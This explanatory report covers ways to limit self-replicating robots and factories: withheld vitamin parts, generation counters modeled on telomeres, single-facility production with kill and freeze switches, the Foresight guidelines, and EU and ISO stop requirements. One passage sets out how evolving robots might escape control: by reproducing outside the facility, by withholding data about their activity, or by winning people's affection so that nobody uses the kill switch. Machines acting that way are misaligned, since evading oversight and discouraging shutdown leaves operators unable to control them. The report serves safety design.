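Anyone on the factory floor should be able to stop the work, but only a few people should be able to restart it. Someone whose bonus depends on output should not make the decision to restart alone.

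### Withholding a part that the machines cannot make

A vitamin part can limit growth because the chain has to get it from outside. The best choice is small, hard to make and easy to count, such as a special chip that every robot needs. Salvaging chips from old robots would not raise the number of robots, since building each new one would disable an old one.

Stopping chip deliveries halts growth only after the stock runs out. Suppose a chain of 1,000 robots doubles monthly, each new robot needs one chip, and the warehouse holds 500 chips when deliveries stop. The chain will grow to 1,500 robots over about 18 days. To limit growth to 10%, the warehouse must hold no more than 100 chips, which would last about four days. One late delivery could then halt expansion. The supplier could also halt it by withholding chips, even if the owner did not intend to give it that power.

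For their lunar machines, Ellery and Eiben propose two such brakes. People on Earth would control the supply of sodium and chlorine, which the machines need to make strong magnets, clear glass and silicone. A central store at the Moon's south pole would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material, which they need to make tool steel and the cathodes of their vacuum tubes. Without either supply, the machines could not make motors.

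Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central stores become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows, and that withholding salt would not work on Mars. A further difficulty is that their chemical scheme recycles some of its salt, which saves freight but lets the machines continue for longer after deliveries stop.

### Limiting the number of generations

A limit on each machine does not necessarily limit the whole chain. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick, "Autofac", in which every automatic factory must stay within its own area but the network of factories has no limit. The network's owners cannot tell it that the war it supplied is over. Freitas and Merkle point out elsewhere that natural wear would eventually stop each machine from replicating, but wear is too unpredictable to serve as a control.

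Ellery proposes a limit that passes from parent to offspring, modeled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that get shorter each time a cell divides. Each machine's memory would begin with a tail of blank memory cells. Before a machine replicates, it physically removes one memory cell from its tail, and its offspring inherit the shortened tail. When none remain, the machine can no longer replicate. Ellery prefers physical removal to changing a number in software because it is more robust.

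The parent's tail has to shrink as well as the offspring's. When a living cell divides, the original cell no longer exists, but a machine survives its own replication and could otherwise go on building forever. If each machine builds r offspring per generation, the population after i generations is:

P = (1 + r)^i

With two offspring and 13 generations, this gives about 1.6 million machines. One extra cell in the tail would triple that to 4.8 million, so the length of the first tail needs careful checking.

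Ellery himself raises the main objection, which is that a machine that builds two offspring per generation needs a second counter to track when it has built both, and that counter could stick. The machine might then build any number of offspring without shortening its tail again, which he compares to cancer. As a last defence, he suggests a computer virus that stays dormant in each machine's memory and activates if the machine starts on a third offspring. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they only reproduce their own settings and can no longer do useful work. However, the virus could also fail, or disable a working machine by mistake.

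A generation limit also blocks replacement along with growth. If each generation takes a year, no machine in Ellery's example can build after the thirteenth year, even to replace one that has worn out. The owner could supply new tails, but tails would then be another vitamin part.

Ellery is not sure that runaway replication is a realistic danger. He told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that machines could spread only as far as resources allowed, and that he partly aimed to show the public that researchers were working on the problem. His limit makes the most sense for distant probes, which nobody can supply or switch off, whereas the operators of a factory on Earth have simpler options.

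### Building every robot in one place

One option is to build every robot in a single facility, as in Eiben's EvoSphere scheme. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes what people at such a facility could do besides closing it. They could limit the number of robots built each day, test each robot before release, and inspect a new design while it is still a file, deleting it if it fails a safety test.

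A daily production limit makes a slow stop much less dangerous. If the facility can build at most 20 robots a day, a stop that takes 30 days to take effect allows up to 600 more, whether there are already 1,000 robots or a million. The limit no longer holds if the robots can build a second facility, so any new facility needs its own approval.

A facility can be closed temporarily or in part. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) distinguishes a kill switch, which shuts the system down, from a "freeze switch", which ends evolution once the robots have the required properties but leaves the system running. A factory could use a freeze switch to stop all design changes while it continues to make approved models.

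Eiben, Ellers and colleagues discuss three ways evolving robots might escape this control. They think it very unlikely that the robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and would counter this by also controlling an essential ingredient. More realistically, the robots might stop sharing data about what they are doing. A compulsory recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's black box, would partly solve this. Third, the robots might evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, and people might grow fond of them and hesitate to use the kill switch. Some people might come to see the robots as a form of life and question whether it is right to shut them down.

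These escape routes depend on variation and selection, so they matter much less in a plant that copies a fixed design. For an ordinary factory, the more serious objections are practical. A fire at the only facility would stop all production. Ellery and Eiben objected to losing exponential growth on the Moon, but on Earth that loss is mostly an advantage, because the owner can still increase output by enlarging the facility with permission.

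### The Foresight guidelines

Some of these safeguards appeared in the guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organization concerned with nanotechnology, issued in 2000. They are about machines that build with molecular precision, but several of the rules would suit larger ones:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- They should depend completely on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial vitamins that do not exist in nature.
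- They should depend on broadcast instructions in order to replicate.
- Control signals should run through the whole device, so that no part of it works separately.
- Designs should include termination dates.
- Replicating systems should leave audit trails, so that people can trace where each machine came from.

A termination date is a built-in veto that stops a machine even if everyone has forgotten about it. It requires a clock that nobody can reset, and the machine must fail safely if the date arrives in the middle of a job.

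Compliance with the guidelines is voluntary. They propose cheaper insurance for companies that certify that they comply, and were modeled on the rules American biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed without being required to. The nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first corporate supporter. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, but according to Freitas and Merkle the final law provided only for a study of molecular self-assembly.

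The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", though he added that they could be relaxed later. In a later draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. A ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, and rules that were too strict could drive research underground. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary rules to stop sabotage, but not against using them to prevent accidents, because a company that wants to avoid an accident has no reason to evade them.

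The guidelines may also focus on the wrong risk. The institute's own article, *Self-replicating machines and risk*, calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging whether a machine could run away or be hijacked. Jacobstein likewise argues that the main risk of advanced manufacturing comes from what the machines make. A factory that cannot copy itself could still make weapons, so limiting growth does not remove the need to approve products.

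### What European law and ISO 10218 require

Binding rules on stopping machines already exist, although they were written for ordinary machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its corrected text, applies from 20 January 2027. Most machines must have an emergency stop. Releasing the stop button must allow a restart but not trigger one. If several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

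Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its decisions and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The act would originally have applied this requirement directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery.

That changed when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both laws. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer cover machinery, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The stated aim is to simplify the rules by regulating high-risk AI in machinery through machinery law.

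The omnibus also postponed the high-risk obligations for other systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that remain in the original section. A factory controller that only runs machines would probably fall outside both groups, but one that also assigns work to people based on their behaviour might count as an employment system, in which case Article 14 would apply from December 2027.

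Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and until then manufacturers have no equivalent duties on matters such as data quality and AI-specific cybersecurity. The article's hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a person and leaves no record of why. The gap is narrower for stops than for records and testing, because the general rules on emergency stops apply to machines with or without AI.

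ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robots, and the other covers complete installations. Both deal with emergency stops and protective stops, which halt a robot when, for example, a person enters its working area. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

None of the three has special rules for machines that make machines. A robot that builds robots has to be safe for the people around it, and so does every robot it builds. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company also counts as the manufacturer of machines it makes for its own use, so it remains responsible for robots that join its own line. But these rules cover the danger from a machine or an installation, and don't treat the number of machines as a danger in itself. A company could double its robots every month without breaking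 the rules, as long as each robot was safe and had a working stop. For now, a limit on growth has to come from elsewhere, such as a planning permit, a supply contract or the owner's own rules.
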